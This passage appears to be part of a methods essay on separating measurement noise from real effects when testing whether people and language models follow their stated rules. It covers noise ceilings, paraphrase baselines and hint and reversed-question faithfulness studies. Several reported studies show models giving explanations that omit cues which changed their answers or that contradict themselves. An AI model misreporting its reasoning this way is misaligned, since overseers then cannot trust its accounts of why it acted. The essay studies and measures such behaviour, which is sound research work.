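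Disattenuation would be useless here. The Spearman-Brown formula turns the correlation of 0.021 into a reliability of 0.04. If stated priorities had a reliability of 0.76, the tester would have to divide the observed correlation by about 0.18. With 1,300 people, sampling error alone gives the observed correlation a margin of about ±0.05, which the division would widen to ±0.31, even if both reliabilities were known exactly.

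The results in the table avoid this problem because they come from a regression over the whole sample, which doesn't require a precise weight for each person. Random error in the outcome makes the estimated effect less certain but doesn't shrink it on average, whereas error in the stated priorities does. PRISM participants stated their priorities only once, so the researchers could not estimate how reliable those answers were.

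People's specific requests were more informative than their general priorities. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight in their scores, but participants' relative priorities among the surveyed qualities didn't predict this weight. Some of what looks like poor self-knowledge may therefore come from asking about qualities that are too abstract.

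### Where the correction fails

**The corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation.** In the home-buying study, an observed correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.54 would have produced a corrected value above 1. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* includes a simulation based on realistic values from psychological tasks, in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72.

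Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, describes the option of reporting a corrected correlation above 1 as 1.0. A reader might then conclude that the two measures capture the same thing, but *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (2019) points out that chance may explain the result equally well. Reporting the uncapped value with its confidence interval is more informative.

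**The confidence interval is often wide.** The observed correlation and both reliabilities are estimates, so all three add uncertainty. A common method treats the reliabilities as known, which makes the interval too narrow. For one attribute with the home-buying study's average figures, the corrected correlation is 0.90. A rough 95% interval, treating the three estimates as independent, is 0.74 to 1.10. These data therefore can't distinguish fairly good self-knowledge from perfect self-knowledge, and the interval doesn't include uncertainty about which reliability to use.

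Low reliability makes this worse. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied the correction to several datasets. For peer reviews, where one measure had low reliability, the interval went above 1 in 42% of resamples without the Spearman-Brown adjustment. The paper therefore reports the observed correlations and the reliabilities next to the corrected values.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) proposes a more cautious procedure. It first tests whether each reliability is distinguishable from zero, and makes no correction if either is not. The PRISM weights, whose split-half correlation is 0.021, would fail this test. If both reliabilities pass, the procedure corrects using their upper confidence limits instead of their estimates, so it tends to correct too little. In the home-buying study, upper limits of roughly 0.81 and 0.56 would give a corrected correlation of 0.80 instead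 of 0.90.

**The two measures may share errors.** Spearman's formula assumes that noise can only lower a correlation, but errors that affect both measures can raise it, as *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* shows. If the errors correlate at c, the observed correlation becomes

r_XY = ρ × √(r_XX × r_YY) + c × √((1 − r_XX) × (1 − r_YY)).

With the home-buying study's reliabilities, a c of just 0.2 would lower the corrected correlation from 0.90 to 0.78.

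Errors like these are plausible in that study. After a terrible commute, a buyer might give commuting extra weight that day and accurately report doing so. The next day, both weights return to normal. This change lowers the test-retest reliability of both measures as if it were error, even though the stated weight correctly followed the revealed one. The tester can check for this by correlating the first day's stated weights with the second day's revealed weights, and the reverse. If these correlations are clearly lower than the same-day ones, the measures share variation that doesn't last from one day to the next.

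Zhang and colleagues tested whether adding meaningless words had the most effect on questions a model was unsure about. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and its change in accuracy was 0.66 when they calculated both from the same answers, but 0.21 when they used separate answers for each. Using the same answers can inflate the correlation because a few unlucky wrong answers without the extra words could make a model look unsure about a question and also make its accuracy seem to change. Some of the fall reflects the greater noise in smaller sets of answers. The researchers estimate that this noise would reduce even a perfect correlation to about 0.43, so the observed 0.21 suggests a true value of around 0.5.

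The error may also depend on the true score, which Spearman's formula doesn't account for. For example, Cash and Oppenheimer's statistical model pulls very high and very low weights towards the average, so a buyer who cares only about the mortgage will appear to care about other things too.

**Reliability doesn't transfer between samples** because, like the intraclass correlation, it depends on how much the respondents or items vary as well as on noise. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the split-half correlation for gpt-oss-120b was 0.60 on MMLU-Pro and 0.22 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, even though the model and the number of answers per question were the same.

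Borrowing reliabilities from another group is especially risky when comparing people with models. Plunkett and colleagues' correlation for GPT-4o was 0.54, the same as for the home buyers. Correcting it with the buyers' reliabilities would raise it to 0.90, as it did for the buyers, but we have no reason to think GPT-4o's weights were equally noisy. Each group needs its own reliabilities, measured on the same task as the correlation.

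**The correction doesn't improve the weights.** Schumacker, summarising a 1996 paper by Paul Muchinsky, notes that disattenuation doesn't change how well the measures predict, and that corrected correlations can't be compared directly with uncorrected ones. An estate agent who relies on a buyer's stated weights will predict about 82% of the next day's choices whether the corrected correlation is 0.72 or 0.90.

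## Setting a noise ceiling for how well a stated rule can fit

In the home-buying study, the weights people stated on one day predicted about 82% of the choices they made on another. To judge whether 82% is good, we need to know the *noise ceiling*, the best score any rule could reach given how variable the answers are. No set of weights can perfectly predict someone who sometimes chooses differently between the same homes.

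### The ceiling for yes-or-no answers

Suppose a renter sees the same pair of flats many times and picks the cheaper one 80% of the time. A rule that predicts the cheaper flat will match 80% of these answers, and a rule that predicts the other flat will match 20%. In general, if a respondent gives one of two answers to an item with probability q, no fixed rule can match more than

max(q, 1 − q)

of the answers to that item. The ceiling for a whole test is the average over its items. A fixed rule is one that makes the same prediction every time the item appears. A rule that also used the time of day or the flats' positions on the screen might do better, but then some of the variation wasn't noise.

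The tester can't observe q and has to use the share of answers in a few repeats instead, which makes the ceiling too high. Suppose a respondent answers by flipping a coin, so q and the ceiling are both 50%. If the tester asks three times, the answers all match a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise. The more common answer therefore makes up 1/4 × 100% + 3/4 × 67%, or 75%, of the answers on average, and the tester would conclude that a good rule could match three quarters of this respondent's answers instead of half.

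This happens because the tester uses the same answers to choose the best prediction and to score it. To fix this, the tester can set one answer aside, predict it from the majority of the rest (flipping a coin if they tie), check whether the prediction is right, and repeat this for every answer. For a coin-flipper, the other answers don't help predict the one set aside, so the estimate averages 50%, as it should.

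When the respondent does have a preference, however, this method sets the ceiling too low, because the majority of a few answers sometimes goes against that preference. The table shows the average estimate from each method.

| Repeats | Observed shares, true ceiling 50% | Predicting each repeat, true ceiling 50% | Observed shares, true ceiling 80% | Predicting each repeat, true ceiling 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
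| 3 | 75% | 50% | 84% | 68% |
| 5 | 69% | 50% | 81% | 74% |
| 10 | 62% | 50% | 80% | 79% |
| 20 | 59% | 50% | 80% | 80% |

On average, the true ceiling lies between the two estimates or equals one of them. If people remember and copy their earlier answers, both estimates will be too high.

The people choosing flats answered each pair only twice and disagreed with themselves on 18% of pairs. Their ceiling depends on how the noise is spread. If they slip equally often on every pair, their error rate is 10% and the ceiling is 90%, the highest that fits an 18% disagreement rate. At the other extreme, they might choose at random on 36% of pairs and never vary on the rest. This also produces 18% disagreement, but the ceiling is 64% + 18%, or 82%. For the model, which disagreed with itself on 2% of pairs, the ceiling must be between 98% and 99%.

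### Rescaling the scores

A tester can use the ceiling to put different respondents' scores on the same scale:

rescaled score = (observed − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

A score of 1 means that the stated rule fits as well as any rule could, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. People's answers matched their stated rule 82% of the time, and the model's matched 88% of the time. If slips are equally common on every pair, and a rule that guesses would match half the answers, the rescaled scores are:

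| | Observed | Ceiling | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 90% | 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80 |
| Model | 88% | 99% | 0.38 / 0.49 = 0.78 |

People do slightly better than the model, as they did on the true violation share. The two results aren't independent, because the rescaled score is 1 − 2p when error rates are even. But people stay ahead on this score even if slips are uneven, because a lower ceiling would raise their score to as much as 1, while the model's could rise only to 0.79. Sampling error could still explain a gap this small.

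The result is more sensitive to the choice of baseline, which, like the ceiling, has to come from each group's own answers. Suppose both groups would prefer the cheaper flat in 75% of pairs without noise, and the tester measures how much better the stated rule does than always predicting the cheaper flat. Noise lowers the baseline score too, to 70% for people and 74.5% for the model. The rescaled scores become 0.60 for people and 0.55 for the model. Using 70% for both groups would give 0.60 and 0.62, wrongly putting the model ahead.

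### The ceiling for ratings

With ratings, testers usually correlate the predictions with each item's average rating. Even predictions that equalled the true score for every item would not correlate perfectly with these averages, because the averages still contain some noise. Putting a true correlation of 1 and a perfectly reliable prediction into Spearman's formula gives a ceiling of

√(reliability of the average ratings).

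Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used this ceiling to judge how well image-recognition networks predicted 25 people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images looked. They repeatedly split the raters into groups of 12 and 13 and correlated the groups' average ratings, which gave 0.50. The Spearman-Brown formula raises this to 0.67 for all 25 raters, and the ceiling is the square root of 0.67, or 0.82. The best network's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.63, which is 77% of the ceiling.

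The ceiling for a correlation is the square root of the reliability, while the ceiling for R², the share of variance explained, is the reliability itself. The square root is easy to forget. Dividing the network's correlation of 0.63 by 0.67 instead of 0.82 would put it at 94% of the ceiling and make it look almost perfect.

The networks' predictions were noisy as well. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained each network ten times, with different random starting points and different training images, and the predictions from different runs correlated at 0.81 to 0.91. When both sets of measurements are noisy, the ceiling is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Here it falls to √(0.67 × 0.91), or 0.78, for the most repeatable networks and to 0.74 for the least repeatable.

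Using the lower ceiling keeps a network's own inconsistency from counting against it. The networks ResNet152 and EfficientNetB3 had correlations of 0.51 and 0.50, which are 62% and 61% of the common ceiling of 0.82, but 65% and 67% of their own ceilings. EfficientNetB3, the less repeatable network, therefore scores higher than ResNet152 when each is measured against its own ceiling, though both differences are too small to mean much.

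A tester comparing stated and revealed weights faces the same choice. To measure how useful one particular statement is, the tester should use a ceiling that allows only for noise in the revealed weights. The ceiling should allow for noise in both the stated and revealed weights if the tester wants to measure how well respondents know their own weights, apart from slips in reporting them. Dividing by this second ceiling is the same calculation as disattenuation.

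A correlation can also exceed its ceiling. The average authenticity ratings correlated at 0.84 with the same people's ratings of image quality. With reliabilities of 0.67 and 0.76, the ceiling should have been √(0.67 × 0.76), or 0.71. Shared errors probably raised the correlation, since someone who took a passing dislike to an image would rate it lower on both scales.

The overlap between quality and authenticity also let two of the networks, VGG16 and VGG19, predict authenticity mainly by tracking quality. A stated rule can likewise come close to its ceiling if it uses an attribute that is only correlated with the one that matters, such as distance from the city centre instead of commuting time.

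### One person's repeats or agreement between people

The 25 raters scored each image once, so the ceiling of 0.82 counts every difference between them as noise, including lasting differences of opinion. This is reasonable for a network that makes one prediction for the whole group, but wrong for testing whether each person follows their own rule.

Suppose half of a group of renters won't commute for more than 30 minutes, the other half won't commute for more than 60, and nobody contradicts themselves. In 40% of the pairs of flats they choose between, the cheaper flat has a 45-minute commute and the other is within everyone's limit. The group splits evenly on those pairs and agrees on the rest, so no single rule can match more than 60% + 20%, or 80%, of the group's answers. But each person's own rule could match 100% of that person's answers. If people's stated rules match 85% of their answers,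 they score above the 80% between-people ceiling, even though 15% of their answers break those rules. A test of each respondent's own rule therefore needs a ceiling based on that respondent's answers to repeated questions.

A ceiling based on agreement between people also depends on whether the target is the group's average or one person's answers. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked 304 people how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had a given physical attribute, such as a chiselled jawline. On average, 17 people rated each combination of gender and attribute. The researchers correlated the average ratings with those of 16 language models and reported two ceilings.

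One is the correlation between a single person's ratings and the average of everyone else's, averaged over people. The other is √ICC(1,k), the square root of the intraclass correlation for an average of k people's ratings:

ICC(1,k) = σ_τ² / (σ_τ² + σ_ε²/k).

Here σ_τ² is the between-item variance and σ_ε² is the within-item variance, in this case among different people. If these variances are 0.75 and 2.75 and k is 17, ICC(1,k) is 0.82, which gives a ceiling of 0.91, but a typical person would correlate with the average of the others at only about 0.42.

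Only the higher figure limits how well a prediction can match the group's average. The lower one measures how well a typical person matches it. A model that lacks one person's quirks can beat the lower figure without luck, and many of the models matched or exceeded it for attributes of women and non-binary people. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.67. I invented the variances behind my two figures, and real ones would change them, but a score can easily fall between the two. It would then look better than human against the lower figure and well short of perfect against the higher one. Wan and colleagues note that sampling noise can occasionally push a score above even the higher ceiling.

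### How accurate ceiling estimates are

Neuroscientists use noise ceilings to judge how well AI models predict brain activity. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for how far the common estimates should be from the true ceiling, and checks them on simulated recordings, where the true ceiling is known.

When the repeats come from one person under identical conditions, errors in the estimated ceiling follow the same pattern as for yes-or-no answers. Correlating each recording with the average of the others gives a ceiling that is too low, while including that recording in the average usually gives one that is too high. Both estimates approach the true ceiling as the number of repeats grows.

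When the repeats come from different people, both estimates settle below the true ceiling as more repeats are added, because other people's responses only imperfectly predict the stable part of one person's responses. In the simulations, the estimate that should have been too high fell below the true ceiling with about eight people. Dividing by such a ceiling overstates how well a model fits each person, as in the example of the renters with different commuting limits.

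The common ceilings for averaged recordings rely on estimated reliability, which chance can make negative when the signal is weak and there are few items. Researchers set negative estimates to zero but keep the ones that are too high by chance, which raises the average ceiling.

When the only available ceiling is known to be too low, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the uncorrected score to the score divided by that ceiling, capped at 1. If a stated rule's predictions correlate with a respondent's ratings at 0.60 and the ceiling is at least 0.80, the tester would report 0.60 to 0.75.

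### When noise is a poor explanation

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. In one version, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They tested four models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each at two levels of reasoning.

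They fitted a separate logistic regression to each model's choices:

logit(P(A)) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

where d_f is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on attribute f, and β_f is the attribute's weight. The *driver* of a choice is the attribute that contributes most to the option the regression predicts. Suppose each level of efficacy is worth 1.5 and each level of safety is worth 1. If A is one level better on efficacy and B is two levels better on safety, efficacy adds 1.5 in favour of A and safety adds 2 in favour of B. If nothing else differs and β₀ is zero, the regression predicts B, and the driver is safety, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

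The regressions correctly predicted 80.4% of held-out choices. Counting the levels with equal weights predicted 69.2%. The attribute a model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time.

Noise might explain that low figure of 61%. The researchers gave a model each problem 12 times, sampling three answers to each of four versions that varied the order of the attributes and the options. Two answers to the same problem named the same attribute only 62.4% of the time. If the most common attribute has probability q, two answers agree between q² and q of the time, so q could average anywhere from 62% to 79% (√0.624). A model that was always right except for noise could therefore score only slightly above 61%.

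The most common of the 12 answers named the driver, the attribute that best explained the model's choices, only 57.2% of the time. Taking the most common answer removes most of the noise, so this figure would be close to 100% if noise alone explained the wrong answers. The models often settled on a different attribute.

Two choices on the same problem agreed 73.3% of the time, so no fixed rule could predict more than 84% of choices. The regressions came close to this ceiling, so the choices followed a fairly simple pattern that the models' stated reasons only partly described.

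The driver is also an estimate, and some mismatches are close calls. Freedman and Toni divided the choices into quarters by the gap between the largest and second-largest contributions. The stated attribute differed from the driver in 42% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11% in the quarter with the largest. It is harsh to score a reason as wrong because it names the second of two nearly equal attributes.

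Errors in the regressions don't explain all the mismatches, however. The researchers took 314 cases in which the stated attribute and the driver differed, and removed each attribute in turn from the description. Removing the driver changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the stated attribute. Some of these choices would have changed anyway, but that affects both figures.

### Does normalized simulatability gain allow for noise?

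*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* introduces a rescaled score for its test of whether explanations make a model's behaviour easier to predict. The observer in that test is a second language model, called the predictor. It sees the first model's answer to a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and guesses the answer for a slightly different patient. The *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG, is

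NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The NSG has the same form as the rescaled score, with the predictor's accuracy without the explanation as the baseline. But its ceiling is 100%, so it doesn't account for noise in the first model's answers. If the first model sometimes changes its answer when asked again, even a perfect explanation couldn't bring the NSG to 100%. For Qwen3-32B, explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, which gives an NSG of 35.6%.

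The researchers checked how much this matters for two of their 18 models. They sampled many answers to each question and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always guessed the model's most common answer. The highest possible NSG was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Dividing each model's score by its own maximum changes the comparison:

| | NSG | Highest possible NSG | NSG as a share of the maximum |
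|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 38% |

The two models scored almost the same before the correction, but Qwen3-32B is eight points ahead after it. Its explanations helped about as much as Gemma's even though its answers were harder to predict. The published scores of the other 16 models may hide similar differences.

The paper's conclusion that most of the shortfall has causes other than noise still holds after the correction. For Qwen3-32B, the maximum corresponds to a prediction accuracy of about 93.6%. With explanations, predictors were wrong 18.6% of the time, so noise in the model's answers accounts for roughly 6.4 of those 18.6 points, or about a third. For Gemma 3 27B, noise accounts for about a seventh of the errors.

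Some of the rest comes from the predictors' own mistakes rather than unfaithfulness. With the explanations, the strongest predictor was right 84.2% of the time across the models tested, and the weakest 76.9%. Even an accurate explanation can leave a weak predictor unsure what will happen when two details of the patient change.

A model also gets no credit under NSG for admitting that it could have given either answer. In one dilemma about a self-driving car, both options led to five deaths, and GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked one arbitrarily. That explanation may have been faithful, but the predictor still had to guess a single answer to the next question.

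## Baselines for tests that change the input

Some faithfulness tests ask a question, then ask it again after inserting a cue, such as a sentence recommending one option, or altering a single fact. If the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the cue or the fact, the tester counts the explanation as unfaithful. This assumes that the edit caused the change, but a respondent who sometimes gives different answers to the same question would have changed some answers without the edit.

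### Two noise floors

Suppose a tester asks a model to choose a flat from each of 100 pairs, then changes the letting agent's name from Mark to Mary and asks again in a new conversation. The model's choice changes on 15 pairs. It mentions the agent in its explanations for only 4 of those, so it seems to leave out the real cause in the other 11.

To find out how many choices changed because of the name, the tester needs a noise floor. The simplest way to get one is to repeat the identical input and count the choices that change. Suppose 4 do. A model may also react to any new wording, so a stricter floor comes from paraphrasing the input by a similar amount, for example by replacing "spacious" with "roomy". Suppose this changes 11 choices.

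Let R be the share of choices that change after the edit, F the noise floor, and c the share that the name itself would change. If the two kinds of change are independent, the formula for the apparent violation rate applies, with F in place of the error rate and c in place of the true violation share:

R = F + c(1 − 2F)

c = (R − F) / (1 − 2F).

| Noise floor | F | Estimated share changed by the name (c) |
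|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15% |
| Identical input | 4% | 12% |
| Paraphrase | 11% | 5% |

The tester shouldn't subtract both floors, because the paraphrase floor already includes random variation. If the name changed only about 5 choices, the 4 explanations that mention the agent might cover nearly all of them, but the tester can't tell which choices the name changed.

The baseline matters less when a cue has a large effect. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave small language models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with a sentence saying that an expert had settled on a particular wrong option. Without the sentence, three models chose that option about 22% of the time, partly because they tend to choose options near the top of the list. The sentence raised this by 64 to 68 percentage points. About a quarter of the answers that matched the cue would therefore have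 matched it anyway, and an explanation that leaves out the expert may be accurate in those cases. But three of the four models tested credited the expert in their explanations on at most 1.8% of questions, and the fourth did so on 6.4%. The answers that would have matched anyway are too few to explain how rarely the models credited the expert.

An explanation that omits a cue may still be faithful, even if the cue clearly changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation compresses a complicated computation and can be incomplete without being false. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed a hint test passed other faithfulness tests. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed more computation for their answers. A tester should therefore keep the amount of computation fixed and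 sample each explanation more than once.

### Swapping a patient's gender

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, apply both floors to tests for bias in language models. They argue that every edit changes both a fact and the wording. Replacing "he" with "she" changes a patient's gender and also the text, and either change could alter the diagnosis.

One study swapped all the gendered words in 919 medical questions where gender shouldn't affect the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When the study instead paraphrased one sentence, changing about the same share of tokens, the model changed 14.1%. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). These rates correspond to about 137 and 130 changed answers, so a tester who found 137 explanations that didn't mention gender couldn't count them all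 as unfaithful.

A 70-billion-parameter version changed fewer of its answers, 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. The difference between these two rates was statistically significant (p = 0.04), so gender does seem to have affected the larger model, but by much less than the raw 7.4% suggests.

The baseline paraphrase has to change as much of the text as the edit being tested. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers to two treatment questions 5% to 6% of the time when Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, and 13% to 14% of the time when they paraphrased 60%. Using a complete rewrite as the baseline for a one-word edit would therefore hide a real effect, and using a one-word paraphrase as the baseline for a complete rewrite would create a false one.

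A paraphrase can also set the floor too high. Even careful rewording may make a symptom sound more serious, which would justify a different answer. An effect that doesn't exceed the paraphrase floor may therefore still be real.

### Five significant results out of 120

An earlier study, MedPerturb, reported that changes in gender and writing style affected language models' treatment decisions more than those of human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated part of it with 100 patient descriptions and two Llama 3.1 models. The models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as lab tests. The researchers edited the descriptions in four ways, by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language or adding colourful language. They applied five measures of how much the answers changed to each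 combination of model, question and edit, for a total of 120 tests.

If none of the edits had any effect, about six of 120 tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The researchers therefore used a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests in a group. Each group had 12 tests, so a result needed a p-value below about 0.004. Only five tests passed against the paraphrase floor, all for colourful language in the smaller model and none for gender edits.

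Comparing the edits only with repeats of the identical prompt would have made more of their effects look meaningful. Yang and colleagues sampled 10 answers to each original description and 10 to each edited one. They pooled the 20 answers and randomly divided them into two groups of 10, repeating this 10,000 times to see how often the random groups differed as much as the original and edited groups did. The difference exceeded sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the model's sensitivity to paraphrasing.

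Another reason some of the 12 may have dropped out is that the two comparisons used different statistics, and the paraphrase test was more demanding. It required an edit to change answers more than a paraphrase did, while the other test required only that the edit change them at all. The researchers don't try to determine how much this contributed.

If changing the gender in an input changes the answer no more often than paraphrasing the input does, the tester shouldn't attribute the change to gender. The explanation may still be incomplete, because the wording may be a cause that it left out.

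### Why answer probabilities reveal more than changed answers

The *flip rate*, the share of answers that change, misses any effect too small to change an answer. Suppose an edit lowers the probability that a model says yes from 95% to 85%. Its most likely answer is still yes, so the flip rate usually misses the drop. Two of the other measures Yang and colleagues used, mutual information and the phi coefficient, also depend only on the final answers.

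The remaining two compare the probabilities directly. One is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, or JSD:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

P and Q are an answer's probabilities before and after the edit, M is their average, and each sum runs over the possible answers. JSD is 0 when the probabilities don't change and 1 when the two versions never produce the same answer. It is about 0.02 for the fall from 95% to 85%. The other measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is similar but has no upper limit.

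Each description has one JSD for the edit and one for the paraphrase, so the tester can subtract the paraphrase's JSD from the edit's and use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. Pairing accounts for some descriptions being sensitive to any change. The flip rate is a single number for the whole set, so the researchers instead resampled the descriptions with replacement 1,000 times and counted how often the edit's flip rate failed to exceed the paraphrase's.

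Flip rates are particularly weak when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Llama 3.1 8B classified 99 of the 100 patients as needing resources, so a changed answer was unlikely. In simulations with known effects, the two probability measures detected moderate effects far more often than the other three, whose detection rates were often only slightly above their false-positive rate of about 5%.

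Some companies don't provide these probabilities, and they are of little use when a model reasons before answering. In those cases, the tester can sample the model's answer to each version many times and compare the shares of yes and no.

Yang and colleagues also checked that the method could find a real bias. They asked Qwen3-32B whether 4,472 short biographies described professors or nurses, and swapped the gender in each. Changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.49, a 38% drop in the odds. Yet the gender swap flipped the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did, because the model was usually very sure of its answer.

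This test could also use the direction of the change. General sensitivity to wording should shift the answer towards "professor" for some biographies and towards "nurse" for others, and these shifts tend to cancel out, whereas a gender bias shifts the answers in the same direction. The researchers therefore used a regression to estimate the average shift towards "nurse" when a biography is changed to describe a woman.

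Another of their comparisons lacked this advantage. In 70 decisions about people, changing the person's race from white to Black raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of saying yes by 1.00 on average, twice the shift in the biographies. None of the 14 changes of race, gender or age exceeded the paraphrase floor. But these tests compared only the size of the shifts, so they could miss a consistent shift in one direction if paraphrasing caused equally large shifts in both directions.

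### Hints that point to the correct answer

In 2026, researchers replicated a well-known hint test by Anthropic on ten Claude models and twenty others. They added a hint to each multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint and relied on it. All thirty models appeared more faithful when they followed incorrect hints than when they followed correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points.

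Part of this gap came from how the test selects questions. A hint counts only if it differs from the model's answer without one, so correct hints count only on questions the model had got wrong. But when asked such questions again, still without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got them right about 15% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. In the hint test, these new correct answers look like cases where the model followed the hint and failed to mention it.

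The original test corrects for chance switches, but it assumes that they spread evenly over the options. When the hint is correct, they concentrate on the hinted option. If 30 answers to four-option questions changed by chance, an even spread over the other three options would send 10 to the hinted one, but the actual number might be 25.

To check how much this mattered, the researchers asked each of these questions five times without the hint and dropped the question if the model ever answered correctly. This removed about 41% of the cases. The median gap fell from 34 to 19 points, but all thirty models still had a gap.

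The check probably missed some chance switches. A model that gets a question right 10% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting it wrong five times in a row. The remaining gap may also have other causes. A model can mention a correct hint and then solve the problem properly, and the test would not count that as relying on the hint. When the researchers required only a mention, the gap on the full set of questions was about 21 points instead of 34. The scores also depend on which model judges the explanations.

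### Contradictions that persist

Repeated sampling can also separate a systematic contradiction from a slip. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions. One pair asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. A model that says no to both has contradicted itself, but it may not do so if asked again.

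The researchers collected 10 answers to each question, and classed a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all the questions of the same type, its share of yes answers was at least 5 points away from the expected half.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that overall lean.

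If a model guessed at random, about 4% of pairs, or about 200 of the 4,834, would meet the first condition. Random guesses would hardly ever meet the second, because a set of 80 pairs produces 1,600 answers, and close to half of them would be yes. A model that leaned towards yes on some questions and guessed on others could still cause false alarms, but the third condition would remove about half of these.

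The rates ranged from 0.04% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% at temperatures from 0.3 to 1, which is hard to explain by sampling noise. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the river and salt flat questions 200 times each. In 99% of its answers to one question, it correctly said that the river wasn't south of the salt flat, usually by comparing latitudes. But in 63% of its answers to the other, it also denied that the salt flat was south of the river, often on the grounds that places on different continents can't be compared this way.

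Arcuschin and colleagues retested the unfaithful pairs from the eight models with the lowest rates, using 100 answers per question. On average, 76% still met the conditions. Some drop was likely, because choosing pairs for extreme results also selects for luck. A pair that dropped out may still contain a systematic contradiction, since a true accuracy gap of 45 points would fail the first condition. The retest covered only pairs that had already met the conditions, so it doesn't show how many unfaithful pairs the first round missed.

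Reversing a question changes its wording as well as its correct answer, and the new wording might lead a model to recall different facts. The researchers acknowledge this, but they found that they could partly predict a Llama model's lean towards yes or no from its internal activity before it began to reason. This suggests that the lean isn't only a result of which facts the model recalls while reasoning.

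### A control group that sees no cue

Psychologists have run into the same selection problem as the testers who gave models correct hints. In a *free-choice experiment*, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls, which psychologists long took as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more.

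Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, explain how noise in ratings can make preferences appear to change after a choice when they haven't. Suppose a renter's true liking is 6.5 for one flat and 7.5 for another, but noise leads the renter to rate both 7 at first. The renter will probably choose the second flat. The next ratings will average 6.5 and 7.5, so the choice will appear to have moved the ratings one point apart.

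In 2010, Chen and Risen proposed solving this problem with a control condition in which people rate the items twice before choosing. Their choice can't have influenced either rating, so any apparent effect must come from noise. An earlier analysis of 18 studies had put the effect of choosing at 0.61 standard deviations. In four studies that dealt with the problem, mostly by using this control, Izuma and Murayama found a smaller but still statistically significant average of 0.26.

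A test that inserts a cue needs a similar control. The tester randomly divides people into two groups and asks both the same questions twice, with the same delay. Only one group sees the cue the second time. Suppose 30% of answers in the cued group switch to the flat the cue recommends, compared with 12% in the control group. The cue accounts for about 18 of the 30 percentage points. If people mention the recommendation after 9 of every 30 switches, the raw rate is 30%, but the rate for switches the cue caused could be as high as 50% (9 of 18). The control group also accounts for memory, since people in both groups may recall and repeat their first answers.

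The control group should experience everything except the cue. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* describes an experiment on whether social pressure changes people's opinions about the firing of Joe Paterno, an American football coach. One group discussed the firing with people working for the experimenters. The control group read the same information and a summary of the same arguments alone, then answered again. The control group's changes of opinion are the baseline for measuring the effect of social pressure, much as changes after a paraphrase are the baseline for a gender swap. Measuring how many people would have changed their answers without reading anything would require a third group that simply answered twice.

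## Errors in recording the rule and scoring the answers

The corrections so far assume that the tester knows exactly what the stated rule is and whether each answer follows it. That is nearly true when the rule is a 45-minute limit and the answers are choices between two flats. But a respondent may state its rule differently each time, the tester has to turn the rule into predictions, and someone has to judge whether each free-text answer matches them. Errors at any of these steps can make it look as if the respondent broke its rule.

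### Asking for the rule more than once

Suppose a tester asks the model for its flat-hunting rule in five new conversations and gets three versions. The tester works out what each version predicts for the same 100 pairs and scores the model's choices against those predictions.

| Stated version | Times stated | Predictions that differ from the first version | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
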